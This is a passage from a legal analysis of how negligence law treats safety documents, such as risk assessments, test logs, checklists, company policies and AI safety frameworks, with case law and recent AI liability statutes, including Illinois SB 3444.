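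Smith accepted that a failure to assess risks can never be the direct cause of an injury. It leads to liability only if a proper assessment would probably have resulted in a precaution, and that precaution would probably have avoided the injury. Taken literally, this test can favour claimants. If a judge puts the probability of each step at 60%, the claimant satisfies both, although the chance that an assessment would have prevented the injury in this way is only 36%.

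At the retrial, reported in *Uren v Corporate Leisure (UK) Ltd and Another* (2013), Mr Justice Foskett held that serious injury was reasonably foreseeable and found both the events company and the Ministry of Defence liable to Uren. Both had made risk assessments, but Keoghs' *delegating the non delegable* reports that these were fatally flawed.

### Noise that nobody measured

A failure to keep records can deprive the claimant of the evidence needed to prove the claim. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), a man who had worked on the company's ships blamed noise on board for his hearing loss. The company had a duty to measure the noise but had not done so, so he had no readings to show that it was excessive. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision.

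Lord Justice Longmore thought that a company that had neglected to measure noise levels was in no position to assert that they were acceptable. In such a case, the court should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. A defendant whose breach of duty makes it hard for the claimant to get evidence risks findings against it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a very similar view of poor record-keeping by AI companies.

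*Keefe* could be quite useful against an AI developer that had a duty to test how often its model gave dangerous medical advice and never did. The developer could hardly argue that the rate was low. But the principle helps only with facts that the missing measurements would have shown. The claimant also still needs some evidence for the court to view benevolently, and Seppings had none that anything was on the floor.

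### How long the chip had been on the floor

Kathryn Strong's case in Australia shows how a claimant can prove causation when nobody knows exactly what happened. Strong had lost a leg and walked with crutches. At about 12.30pm on 24 September 2004, one of her crutches slipped on a greasy chip outside a Big W store, in an area where Woolworths, which ran the store, sold goods. She seriously injured her spine. A trial judge awarded her about A$580,000, but the New South Wales Court of Appeal set the award aside because it found that she had not proved causation.

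In *Strong v Woolworths Limited* (French, Gummow and colleagues, 2012), the High Court of Australia restored the trial judgment for the plaintiff by four to one. Woolworths accepted that it had no system for periodically inspecting and cleaning the area where she fell, and no longer disputed that this was negligent. The remaining issue was whether such a system would have prevented the fall.

The court first had to decide what a reasonable system would have been. Woolworths did not need someone watching the floor all the time. The cleaning contract for the neighbouring common areas required an inspection every 15 minutes, but the cleaner recorded one every 20. The majority held that inspections should have been no more than 20 minutes apart.

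They then considered what would have happened under that system. Everyone agreed that an inspection would have found the chip. If it had fallen before 12.10pm, a cleaner would have removed it before Strong arrived, but if it had fallen later, she might have slipped on it even with a good system. She therefore had to show that it had probably fallen before 12.10pm.

Nobody had seen the chip fall, and it could have fallen at any time after staff set up the area at about 8am. From then until 12.10pm was 250 minutes, and the accident happened 20 minutes later. If the chip was equally likely to have fallen at any moment, the chance that it fell before 12.10pm is 250/270, or about 93%. The judges gave no percentage, but they reasoned in the same way and found that the probabilities favoured Strong. They used an earlier judge's example of a shop that should inspect every hour but does not inspect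 all day. If someone slips on a spill eight hours after opening, the spill probably happened in the first seven hours.

The Court of Appeal had rejected this reasoning because people eat chips at lunchtime and the centre had a second cleaner on duty from 11am to 2pm. The majority replied that people also eat chips for breakfast or as a snack. The regular cleaner took her lunch break during those hours, and the contract did not require more frequent inspections then. The arithmetic supports the majority, because even if chips fell faster after noon, the rate would have to be more than 24 times the morning rate for the chip to be more likely to have fallen in the last 20 minutes than earlier.

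The simple calculation somewhat understates the chance that the chip was dropped recently. A chip dropped early in the morning would have had to stay there unnoticed, and Woolworths had an employee near the door whose duties included watching for spills.

Strong's lawyers had also argued that very slight evidence should be enough, because a company without an inspection system has no inspection records or witnesses for the claimant to use. Justice Heydon, who dissented, thought this could help her only if her own evidence on causation had some strength. He also criticised *Ward v Tesco*, which her lawyers had cited. He thought the "evidential" burden in that case most likely meant a tactical one, under which a shop that offers no explanation risks an inference against it but does not automatically lose.

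If a fault entered an AI system with an update, the version history may give the exact date, and the claimant may not need to reason about probabilities in this way. A developer that should have tested every week would have a weak defence if the fault had been there for a month, and a much stronger one if it had appeared on the morning of the harm.

### Lost and destroyed records

When a company makes a record and then loses or destroys it, a court may draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against the company. The classic example is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The judge told the jury to presume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise.

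English judges do not automatically draw inferences against a party who destroyed evidence. In *Malhotra v Dhawan* (1997), the Court of Appeal explained that deliberately destroying evidence to obstruct a claim damages a party's credibility. A judge who cannot decide whom to believe may also resolve the doubt against that party. But a judge who is clear about who is telling the truth does not have to accept evidence she disbelieves.

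American federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to lost electronic data, which would include most of an AI developer's test results. The court must find that the company should have preserved the data because it was in litigation or should have expected to be. The court must also find that the company lost the data because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and that nobody can restore or replace the data.

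If the loss of data harms the claimant's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the claimant tell the jury about the loss. The harshest sanctions require a finding that the company intended to keep the claimant from using the data in the litigation. With that finding, the judge may presume that the data was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against the company.

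Suppose a developer automatically deletes its test logs after 90 days. If the logs disappear before anyone has reason to expect a claim, Rule 37(e) provides no sanction. If a claimant's lawyer writes to the developer and it carelessly leaves the deletion running, the judge can take steps to repair the damage but cannot tell the jury to presume that the logs were unfavorable to the developer. If an engineer reads the letter and deletes the logs to keep them from the claimant, the developer could lose the case without a trial.

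Some courts used to allow an adverse inference when a party carelessly lost evidence. The committee that revised Rule 37(e) in 2015 rejected this for electronic data because people may carelessly lose information that would have helped them. The rule does not cover paper, and some federal courts still allow the inference when a party loses paper records through negligence. Courts may therefore treat a checklist signed in ink differently from one completed on a screen.

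The rule also does not cover records that nobody made, so a company that keeps no test logs may seem safer than one that keeps them and carelessly deletes them. *Keefe* partly removes that advantage in England. A 2024 EU directive requires courts to presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

### Blank entries

A blank entry on a checklist can be stronger evidence than having no checklist, because the company evidently thought the step worth listing. Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use the absence of an entry in a business record to prove that something did not happen. The company must have regularly recorded such matters, and the record must meet the usual conditions for business records, including the exception for untrustworthy ones. In England, section 9 of the Civil Evidence Act 1995 allows an officer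 of the business to prove the absence of an entry by affidavit.

A blank line for self-harm testing would be quite damaging if the developer had completed that line for every earlier release, but much less so if staff often left it empty. The refusals book in *Croydon v Pinch A Pound* was so incomplete that a missing entry was poor evidence that nobody had refused a sale. The engineer could also testify that she ran the test and forgot to record it, preferably with supporting computer logs.

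If a manager signed the checklist with the line for a test left blank, the claimant might argue that the company knowingly released the system without that test. The manager may have had a good reason, such as the test not applying to that model, but would need to explain it to the jury years later. If the manager had written "not applicable" and the reason on the checklist at the time, that would have been much more convincing.

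Defendants can use Rule 803(7) too. A developer that logs every user complaint could offer an empty complaints log to show that nobody had reported the fault before the accident.

### Checklists adopted after an accident

Companies often introduce a checklist because someone has been hurt. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a claimant from proving negligence or a product defect by pointing to measures taken after the injury that would have made it less likely. Without the rule, companies might delay improvements for fear of helping the claimant. A later improvement is also weak evidence of earlier carelessness, since people learn from accidents they could not reasonably have foreseen.

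Under Rule 407, the claimant may still use the new checklist for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness, or proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it. The rule also does not exclude a checklist adopted before the claimant's injury. If a developer adopts one after a user is injured and another user suffers the same injury a month later, the second user may use the checklist, which may show that the developer knew of the danger.

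English courts reach a similar result without excluding the evidence. Donna Egan, a nurse in Manchester, hurt her back when a patient hoist stopped suddenly, probably because it had caught on a plinth under the bath. The hospital later installed a hoist dedicated to that bath. In *Egan v Central Manchester & Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2008), Lady Justice Smith held that installing the new hoist did not make the earlier failure to provide one a breach of duty, since the installation was part of a general modernisation.

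### Failing to record and failing to act

Egan won her appeal for a different reason. The hospital had made no risk assessment, but the trial judge decided that one would have made no difference because she already knew about the plinth. Smith thought that this did not defeat her claim, because the regulations separately required the hospital to reduce the risk to the lowest level reasonably practicable, and the hospital had to prove that it had done so. Floor markings, or a plinth that the nurse could see, would have cost little and probably prevented the accident. Egan recovered half her damages because she had also been careless. She succeeded because of the missing precautions rather than the missing assessment, although Smith acknowledged that the duty was much higher than in negligence.

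The same distinction can protect a defendant. Hungerford-Welch (2008), in *Health and Safety*, explains that in *Parr v Gravatom Engineering Systems* (2007) the Court of Appeal held that a missing assessment does not cause an injury if the employer took the appropriate steps anyway.

Siddique's 2026 decision concerned Dean Ward, an experienced driver who broke his elbow when he fell from a new type of car transporter. His employer's safety manager testified that the company would have assessed the new model, but his written statement said that he had not updated the assessment because he considered the risks the same. Siddique found that a reasonably prudent employer would have made a new assessment. However, the company had a general assessment covering the danger of climbing down, and had trained Ward to keep three points of contact on the new model, which three shorter men had managed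 to do. Siddique found no breach, and thought that Ward had fallen because he was hurrying.

Armstrong treated the lack of documents as strong evidence of breach in itself. Siddique took a different approach, which seems closer to ordinary negligence law because it looks at how carefully the company behaved. However, the pub had less evidence that it had taken care, and both claimants lost on causation as well.

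Even a clear breach of a duty to assess risk does not relieve the claimant of proving causation. Ms Fuller, a council employee, injured her wrist when she fell on some stairs while delivering post, Robin Churchill writes in Local Government Lawyer. According to Mondaq's *Establishing liability for breach of statutory duty*, the trial judge found that she had simply misjudged her footing but felt compelled to allow her claim because the council had made no risk assessment. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2015. It held that Fuller had to prove a causal link, although an employer that fails to assess a lifting or carrying task has an evidential burden to show that the omission did not cause the accident. CLIC's *risk assessment* explains that Hong Kong law also requires a causal link.

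Causation is easier to prove when the missing step would have led to an obvious physical change. After a visitor fell from a low sash window, the defendants accepted that a risk assessment would have led them to fit restrictors limiting how far it opened (Forbes Solicitors' *Risk assessments are the "keystone" to ensuring the safety of the public*). An AI developer is unlikely to concede so much. The claimant would probably need an expert to identify a particular test, show that it would have revealed the fault, and explain what the developer could have done about it. Even then, the developer might argue that it would reasonably have released the system with a warning, which the claimant would have ignored.

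## Judgments on a company's own rules and on industry practice

A company usually writes its own safety checklist, so a blank line shows that it fell short of its own standard. Negligence, however, depends on what a reasonable company would have done. Judges have had to decide how far a jury can rely on a company's own rules when assessing reasonable care, and whether a company escapes liability by doing as much as its competitors.

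### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater at about midnight in fair weather. A gale blew up the next morning, and the last barge in each tow sank off the New Jersey coast. Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater, partly because of a weather report. The only radios on the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were their masters' private sets, which did not work.

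In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs liable for not having working radios. A radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if the crew looked after it, and gave the barges a great deal of protection. The obvious defence was that only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but thought that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that the courts ultimately decide what care the law requires (Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, an edited version of the opinion for economics students). Lawyers cite the case for the rule that industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question.

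Hand did not have to override a custom, because he found that some tugs had radios and some did not. He wrote that when some operators have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right "and the others too slack". A company may therefore be more likely to be found negligent for omitting a precaution when some of its competitors take it than when none do.

The barge owners' own inspections did not protect them either. Their contracts excused them if they had used reasonable means to make the barges seaworthy, and they claimed due diligence. Hand called their examinations of the pumps "perfunctory" and thought proper ones would have prevented the loss.

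### Professional opinion in England

English law gives professionals more protection when practice is divided. Mr Bolam was seriously injured when he flailed during electroconvulsive therapy at Friern Hospital. Staff had not given him a muscle relaxant or restrained him, and doctors disagreed about both precautions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree, and the jury found for the hospital. Under this test, the tug owner could have relied on the respectable lines that sailed without radios.

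The House of Lords limited the protection that expert opinion gives defendants in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup when he twice turned pale and had trouble breathing. The senior registrar knew but did not come, and Patrick later suffered severe brain damage. The hospital accepted that she should have come, but she said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had. The experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. According to isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the Lords held that a defendant can be liable despite supporting expert opinion if the judge is not satisfied that the opinion is "reasonable or responsible".

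Judges seldom reject a body of professional opinion as illogical. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* notes that Lord Browne-Wilkinson found the defence experts' opinion in *Bolitho* itself to be logical, so the doctor won at every stage. But The WIRH describes a later case in which the judge accepted that a body of surgeons shared the defendant's view and still found no logical basis for it. Extra steps to reduce the risk of complications would not have been unduly burdensome for a competent surgeon.

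It is unclear whether English courts would apply *Bolam* to AI developers. If they did, a developer would have to find responsible engineers who thought its testing acceptable, preferably some who did not work for it. Its own checklist would not be enough, since one company's document does not represent a body of professional opinion.

### Breach of a company's own safety rule

American courts have decided many cases about companies that broke their own rules. Nearly all agree that breaking such a rule is not automatically negligence. They disagree about whether the jury should hear of the rule at all and how much other evidence the claimant needs.

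*Peal ex rel. Peal v. Smith* (North Carolina Court of Appeals, 1994) shows how useful a company rule can be to a claimant. Cianbro was building a bridge over Albemarle Sound, and its employee handbook banned anyone under the influence of alcohol from the site. On 17 October 1986, ten or twelve workers met in the company's parking lot after work to drink beer. Supervisors knew about these gatherings, and two of them joined that day. One of the workers, Howard Smith, then drove across the bridge and hit an oncoming car. The crash killed Regina Peal's father and left her, at 21, with permanent brain damage. The jury awarded her $2.25 million against Smith and Cianbro.

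The court upheld the verdict against Cianbro. It described the breach of a voluntarily adopted safety rule as "some evidence of defendant's negligence", but did not think the handbook alone made the company liable. Peal could also rely on an employer's ordinary duty to control its workers on its own premises. The supervisors had made the rule more damaging by testifying that it was meant to protect the public as well as the workforce.

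California courts have admitted employers' own safety rules as evidence for decades. *The admissibility of a defendant's written policies and procedures* (Watkins, 2008) surveys the cases from a claimant's lawyer's point of view. In *Davis v Johnson* (1954), the court adopted the view of John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence, that an employer's regulations may be some evidence of what the employer believed due care required. In *Dillenbeck v Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a trial judge's exclusion of police rules on driving safely with lights and siren was an error serious enough to reverse the judgment. It reasoned that an employer's safety rules reflect "an informed judgment" about which precautions are feasible without interfering with the work.

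Justice Mosk gave another reason in a 1994 case about a patient who fell from a hospital trolley with its side rails down. He thought a hospital's policies could be more reliable than expert witnesses, because staff write policies to guide future treatment, while experts may be justifying past treatment for a lawsuit. His reasoning applies quite well to a checklist that engineers wrote before anyone complained.

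Defendants can use their policies too. In *Jutzi v County of Los Angeles* (1988), a patient argued that an emergency physician should not have treated an orthopaedic injury. The court allowed the hospital to show the jury its written policy permitting such treatment. If a company can rely on its rules to show that it followed them, it would be hard to justify preventing a claimant from using them to show that the company broke them.

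### Rules that go further than the law requires

Other courts worry that jurors will mistake a company's ambitions for its legal duty. A survey on JD Supra, written to help financial institutions keep their policies out of court, collects many of the decisions. In *Wal-Mart Stores v Wright* (2002), the company's manual required staff to mop up spills within a set time. The Indiana Supreme Court held that the manual reflected only Wal-Mart's subjective view of the standard of care, so the judge should not have based a jury instruction on it. The company might have had other reasons for wanting clean floors, such as attracting customers or protecting its merchandise.

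New York goes further and requires judges to exclude an internal rule that demands more than reasonable care, as the court held in *Branham v Loews Orpheum Cinemas* (2006). A woman returning to her seat during a film had tripped over a child sitting in the aisle. The cinema had a policy of checking the aisles every 15 to 20 minutes, but she could not use it to show that staff should have found the child.

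The position in Texas is less clear. In *FFE Transportation Services v Fulgham*, the Texas Supreme Court wrote that a haulage company's policy on inspecting trailers did not establish the standard of care when "taken alone". A claimant may therefore still be able to use such a policy alongside an expert, although according to JD Supra's survey the case means that company policies are no evidence of the standard.

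In *Discount Tire v Bradford* (2023), a customer in Florida bought two new tyres, and the shop moved his old rear tyres to the front. Those tyres were 14 years old, although company policy was not to service tyres over ten. Bloomberg Law reports that one of the old tyres came apart four months later, and that the customer and his son died in the crash. His widow's own expert called the policy "above and beyond" and stricter than other tyre retailers'.

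The trial judge directed a verdict for Discount Tire but then ordered a new trial, relying on an earlier decision that internal rules are some evidence of the standard of care. *Policies Alone Fall Short* (Burns, 2023) explains that the appeal court reinstated the verdict because, under the same earlier decision, such evidence is not conclusive. No expert had identified an industry standard or regulation that the shop had broken. The widow's claim might have gone to the jury if her expert had testified that careful retailers generally refuse to fit such old tyres.

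### Hospital policies in Michigan and New York

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected both extremes in *Meyers v. Rieck* (Viviano, 2022). Samuel Corrado was recovering in a nursing home with a feeding tube because he had difficulty swallowing. The home's standing order, a written procedure, told nurses to call a doctor immediately if a patient vomited more than once in 24 hours. Corrado vomited twice within about 90 minutes. His nurse gave him an anti-nausea drug and waited another 20 to 30 minutes before trying to call a doctor. When the nurse could not reach one, he told his supervisor and took his break. Corrado died in hospital after inhaling fluid.

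Corrado's daughter argued that the nurses' standard of care was simply to obey the order. The court disagreed. If a home could set its own legal standard, it could protect itself by writing a slack one, such as an order to wait a day before calling anyone. The same court had also reasoned, in 1904, that a company facing liability for falling short of strict rules would find it safer to have none.

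But the court also overruled the lower court's decision that the standing order was irrelevant. The lower court had accepted that the order involved medical judgment about proper treatment, so it made little sense to call the order irrelevant to what proper treatment was. The order could go before the jury if it met the usual rules of evidence and the judge explained how the jury should use it.

The court took this approach from Wigmore, who distinguished between using a defendant's rule as evidence and using it as the legal standard. He would let the jury hear the rule with "an express caution that it is merely evidential". Suppose an AI developer's checklist calls for 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and its engineers run 900. If the checklist were the legal standard, the developer would be in breach. As evidence, the checklist suggests that people who knew the system thought 1,000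 conversations worthwhile, but the jury could still decide that 900 were enough, or that even 1,000 would have been too few.

In *Gillespie v Black*, the New York judge Kupferman (2025) was less willing to trust jurors with this distinction. The case involved a hospital policy of treating possible cardiac chest pain as a heart attack until staff could rule one out. James Gillespie had reported pain in his upper left back and rib. The triage nurse recorded "rib pain" and did not select "chest pain" from the options because she did not think he was complaining of it.

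Kupferman excluded the policy. New York courts had admitted hospital rules as some evidence of negligence when the rules concerned common-sense precautions that took no professional skill, such as raising bed rails. Deciding whether a patient's pain is cardiac does take skill, and the policy did not define chest pain. He thought that expert evidence would prove a misdiagnosis more directly, and that the policy would only confuse the jury and start further arguments about when it applied. He left open whether it could be admitted for some other purpose.

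The items on an AI developer's checklist might divide in a similar way. Anyone can understand what it means to leave out an item such as "run the self-harm test on the final version", so it resembles the bed rails. An item such as "confirm that the remaining risk is acceptable" is much closer to diagnosing chest pain, and a claimant who relied on it would need an expert to explain what a competent engineer would have concluded from the results.

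### Whether liability discourages ambitious rules

The main argument for excluding company rules is that using them in court punishes companies for setting themselves high standards. In *Titchnell v United States* (1982), a federal appeals court considered a hospital that sets itself a higher standard than neighbouring hospitals do. Its staff might fall below that standard while still giving better care than the law requires. If the hospital were liable, it would be worse off than one that had never set the higher standard.

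Lawyers can also make rules vaguer without making them less ambitious. In USLAW (2017), a magazine for defence lawyers, Barrow and Holt compare two shop policies. If the policy is to "regularly inspect the floor", a manager who walked round only twice that day can honestly testify that she followed it. If the policy instead requires an inspection every three hours and an accident happens four hours after the last one, the claimant can point to a violation. Barrow and Holt recommend balancing the need to give staff clear directions against the risk of giving claimants evidence to use.

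This worry has some merit, but vague rules give staff less guidance, and the English slip-and-trip cases suggest that a record of compliance with one proves very little. Companies also write rules to prevent accidents, satisfy insurers and discipline staff. California judges have admitted railway operating rules as evidence since at least 1950, and employers there still write safety rules. The argument seems strongest for a precaution that is expensive, unusual and easy to drop. Few companies would drop a basic test because a lawyer might later ask why they had skipped it.

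In pre-trial disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery, a claimant can often obtain a company's internal rules even if they would be inadmissible at trial. JD Supra's survey also describes a Texas appeal in which an expert used a manufacturer's quality-control reports to support her opinion that contamination had made a component fail. The manufacturer relied on *Fulgham*, but the court thought that case concerned the standard of care and did not stop an expert from using the reports as evidence of causation. A court might similarly exclude an AI developer's rule about testing while admitting the test results.

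### Safety frameworks as the standard of care

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks describing how they will test for and limit severe risks. A claimant might argue that a framework sets the standard of care for the company that wrote it, or for the whole industry.

In California, the framework would probably be admissible against the company that wrote it. A New York court might exclude it if the company showed that the framework promised more than reasonable care. That could be difficult to show because there is no agreed level of ordinary care to compare it with, and awkward if the company had told the public that its framework was simply the responsible way to build AI. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects claimants to cite internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as self-imposed duties, and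 defendants to reply that no settled standard existed at the time. She advises companies to have policies, but realistic ones that they can show they carried out.

The harm must also be one the framework was meant to prevent. The supervisors in *Peal* admitted that the alcohol rule was meant to protect other drivers. A framework about biological weapons would be of little use to someone suing over a chatbot's bad medical advice.

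Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue more broadly that voluntary standards already carry legal force throughout the industry. They first cite the generative AI supplement to NIST's AI risk framework, which suggests that developers devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. The voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023 also named the NIST framework as an example of how they could develop shared standards. Kierans and colleagues conclude that "the accepted standard of practice" is to document testing and safety measures throughout development and to have a plan for halting. They think a company without such a plan would be liable for any damage that follows.

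Kierans and colleagues concede that many developers do not appear to have such a plan, which would make it difficult to call it accepted practice. They cite *The T.J. Hooper* in response, because it allows a court to require a reasonable precaution that most of the industry omits. They are right, but the claimant would then have to show that the plan was worth its cost, as Hand did for radios. NIST's recommendation would not be enough by itself, and NIST tells organisations to apply its framework as best suits their needs and resources.

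The argument also does not address causation. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, a plan that applied only to much more dangerous capabilities would not have prevented the break-in.

Custom is particularly hard to establish in such a small industry. Ramakrishnan describes a handful of companies at the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If only three of those five run a certain test, it is hard to say whether the test is customary, and one company changing its mind could turn that majority into a minority. A Virginia court once doubted that one hospital's policies could prove the custom of the medical profession, and suggested trade and professional organisations as better sources. Because there are so few frontier developers, each company's policy is stronger evidence of industry practice, but it may still reflect only that company's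 products and strategy.

Hand's narrower reasoning may therefore be more useful to claimants than the argument from accepted practice. They would need to prove only that at least one comparable developer took the precaution and that it was cheap and effective, not that it was customary. Effectiveness could be difficult to prove, because experts may disagree about whether a safety test finds the faults that matter, whereas everyone knew what a radio did for a tug. A claimant would have a stronger case if the other developer had published results showing that its test caught the fault at issue.

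If a developer followed its own framework, its compliance would be evidence of care, as the hospital's policy was in *Jutzi*. But a company cannot make a release reasonable by writing a framework that permits it, as the Michigan court's example of the order to wait a day illustrates.

### The incentive not to investigate

Kierans and colleagues expect thorough documentation to reduce liability for responsible developers. Ramakrishnan is less optimistic, because the records a developer can use as proof of diligence also give claimants' lawyers more to attack. A test report may help prove that the model causes a particular kind of harm. It may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages, an additional award meant to punish the defendant.

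Both could be right, depending on the test results. A developer that finds a fault, fixes it and records the repair has useful evidence of care, but if it releases the model without fixing the fault, the report would hurt its defense in court. The developer has to decide whether to test before it knows the results, and its lawyers may prefer that it not test.

According to Ramakrishnan, companies already have commercial reasons to avoid learning about their products' risks, because bad results can harm their reputation. In other dangerous industries, regulators counter this by requiring tests or reports. He thinks the problem is worse for frontier AI because regulation is weaker and society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

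The same incentive could affect how a company releases a model. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show who used it in a cyberattack. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can run a copy privately, and the victim may never prove which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights is therefore riskier but leaves less evidence of causation. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law at least partly corrects this, because a jury may find the decision to publish careless.

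He considers several laws that could make ignorance more expensive for developers. A developer that loses a negligence case could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm, disclose it, or hire competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for not having hired such evaluators. Legislatures could also penalise a developer for omitting a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used, if the omission plausibly caused the catastrophe.

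The last idea would turn Hand's reasoning about the tugs into a statute. It might also encourage careful developers to publicise their precautions, since their competitors would then have to adopt them or risk the penalty. But a developer that copied every precaution could spend a lot of money on tests that do little good. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and to give independent experts or government officials the power to check that they do so competently.

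Limiting the use of company rules in court is a more modest response. Michigan's caution to the jury does little harm, although jurors may not follow it. New York's exclusion of rules that go beyond reasonable care better protects a developer that wants to write a demanding checklist. Neither does much about Ramakrishnan's concern, because a developer usually has most to fear from the test result, not the rule that required the test. A court that excluded the rule could still admit the result to show what the company knew.

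A legal duty to test would address that concern more directly, since a developer could no longer avoid bad results by choosing not to test. It would also help claimants when a developer ignored the duty, as the neglected duty to measure noise helped the sailor in *Keefe*. But a developer could still satisfy a badly drafted duty with tests that were unlikely to find anything, so someone would have to check the quality of the tests as well as the signatures.

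## Statutes that fix the weight of safety documents

In the cases so far, judges heard the evidence before deciding how much weight to give a safety document. A legislature can decide this in advance, by making a completed document a defence or by making a missing one count against the company. By December 2026, several American states and the European Union had passed laws on safety documents for AI or computer security. Most of the American laws change little for an injured person who sues in negligence, although some failed bills would have changed a great deal.

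### Ohio, Texas and Colorado

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, offers a complete defence, the strongest of the four grades of legal weight. If someone gains unauthorised access to personal information that a business holds, a business that meets the Act's conditions is "entitled to an affirmative defense" against tort claims that blame the breach on poor security. The business must prove that it qualifies for the defence.

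The business must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. How much it has to do depends on its size and resources, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of better tools. If NIST revises the framework, the business has a year to conform to the new version. A programme that nobody follows does not qualify, so the business, much like a council under section 58 of the Highways Act, has to prove that its staff carried out the plan.

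A business without a programme loses only the defence. The Ohio legislature declared that it was not creating a minimum standard or imposing liability on businesses that fall short of one, so a court would judge them under ordinary negligence law. Connecticut's 2021 law gives businesses with a similar programme less protection. It protects them from punitive damages, except in cases of gross negligence, but not from having to compensate their customers.

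The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, resembles Ohio's law in referring to a NIST framework. It bans developing or deploying AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves. A company "may not be found liable" if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Another is an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

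The defence in the Texas act applies only when the state's Attorney General sues for a penalty under the act. In a negligence claim, a Texas company's compliance with NIST's guidance would be only some evidence of care. The defence rewards a company for finding its own faults, whereas Ramakrishnan worries that negligence liability discourages companies from looking for them.

Colorado's 2024 AI act required developers of AI for decisions such as hiring and lending, and the companies using it, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If they produced the required documents and met the act's other requirements, the court had to presume, subject to rebuttal, that they had taken reasonable care. This presumption too applied only in actions by the Attorney General. The legislature postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, according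 to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The 2024 presumption is now useful mainly as a model for other legislatures.

### The liability shield in Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have provided that developers of the most capable AI models "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if they met certain conditions. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused or materially enabled by the model. The model had to do this either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

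The developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at the time of release. The report had to summarise the results of the developer's risk assessments and the steps it took to address any risks. The developer lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means disregarding a known serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless would have kept the protection.

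The threshold could have produced odd results. Suppose an AI agent sabotaged a chemical plant on its own, killing 99 people, seriously hurting nobody else and causing modest property damage. The families of the dead could sue in negligence as usual, but if one more person had died, the developer could rely on the shield. The bill would not have affected a claim by one person injured by a chatbot's advice.

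The bill also required little of the protocol. The protocol had to include a "high-level summary" of the developer's testing procedures, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and precautions, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. The protocol also had to state "whether and how" the developer would use outside experts, so a developer could apparently comply by stating that it would use none. The developer could also redact trade secrets and other proprietary information.

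The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a model it deployed itself, but the shield required the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release". A developer that published a good monitoring plan and then abandoned it after release could have argued that it still met that condition, although abandoning the plan might be evidence of recklessness.

These conditions had exceptions and alternatives. A developer did not need a new protocol or report if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially, in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm, from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Compliance with another state's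 substantially similar framework also counted.

The bill did not require anyone to sign the protocol or the report. It required a certificate only from developers that chose the federal agreement, and the certificate covered only the existence and terms of that agreement. A materially false statement in the certificate would have violated the act, but the bill set no penalty for this.

Ramakrishnan's example of a developer choosing between safety programmes shows how far SB 3444's liability shield departed from negligence law. Under the Hand formula, the developer had to adopt the $200 million programme. Under SB 3444, it could have published a protocol describing the $10 million programme, followed it, and escaped liability for a qualifying catastrophe. The victims would have had to argue that choosing the cheaper programme was reckless.

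*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports the main objections to the bill. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the protocol "a very weak requirement" for near-total protection. Anat Lior, another law professor, pointed out that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI supported it, saying the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

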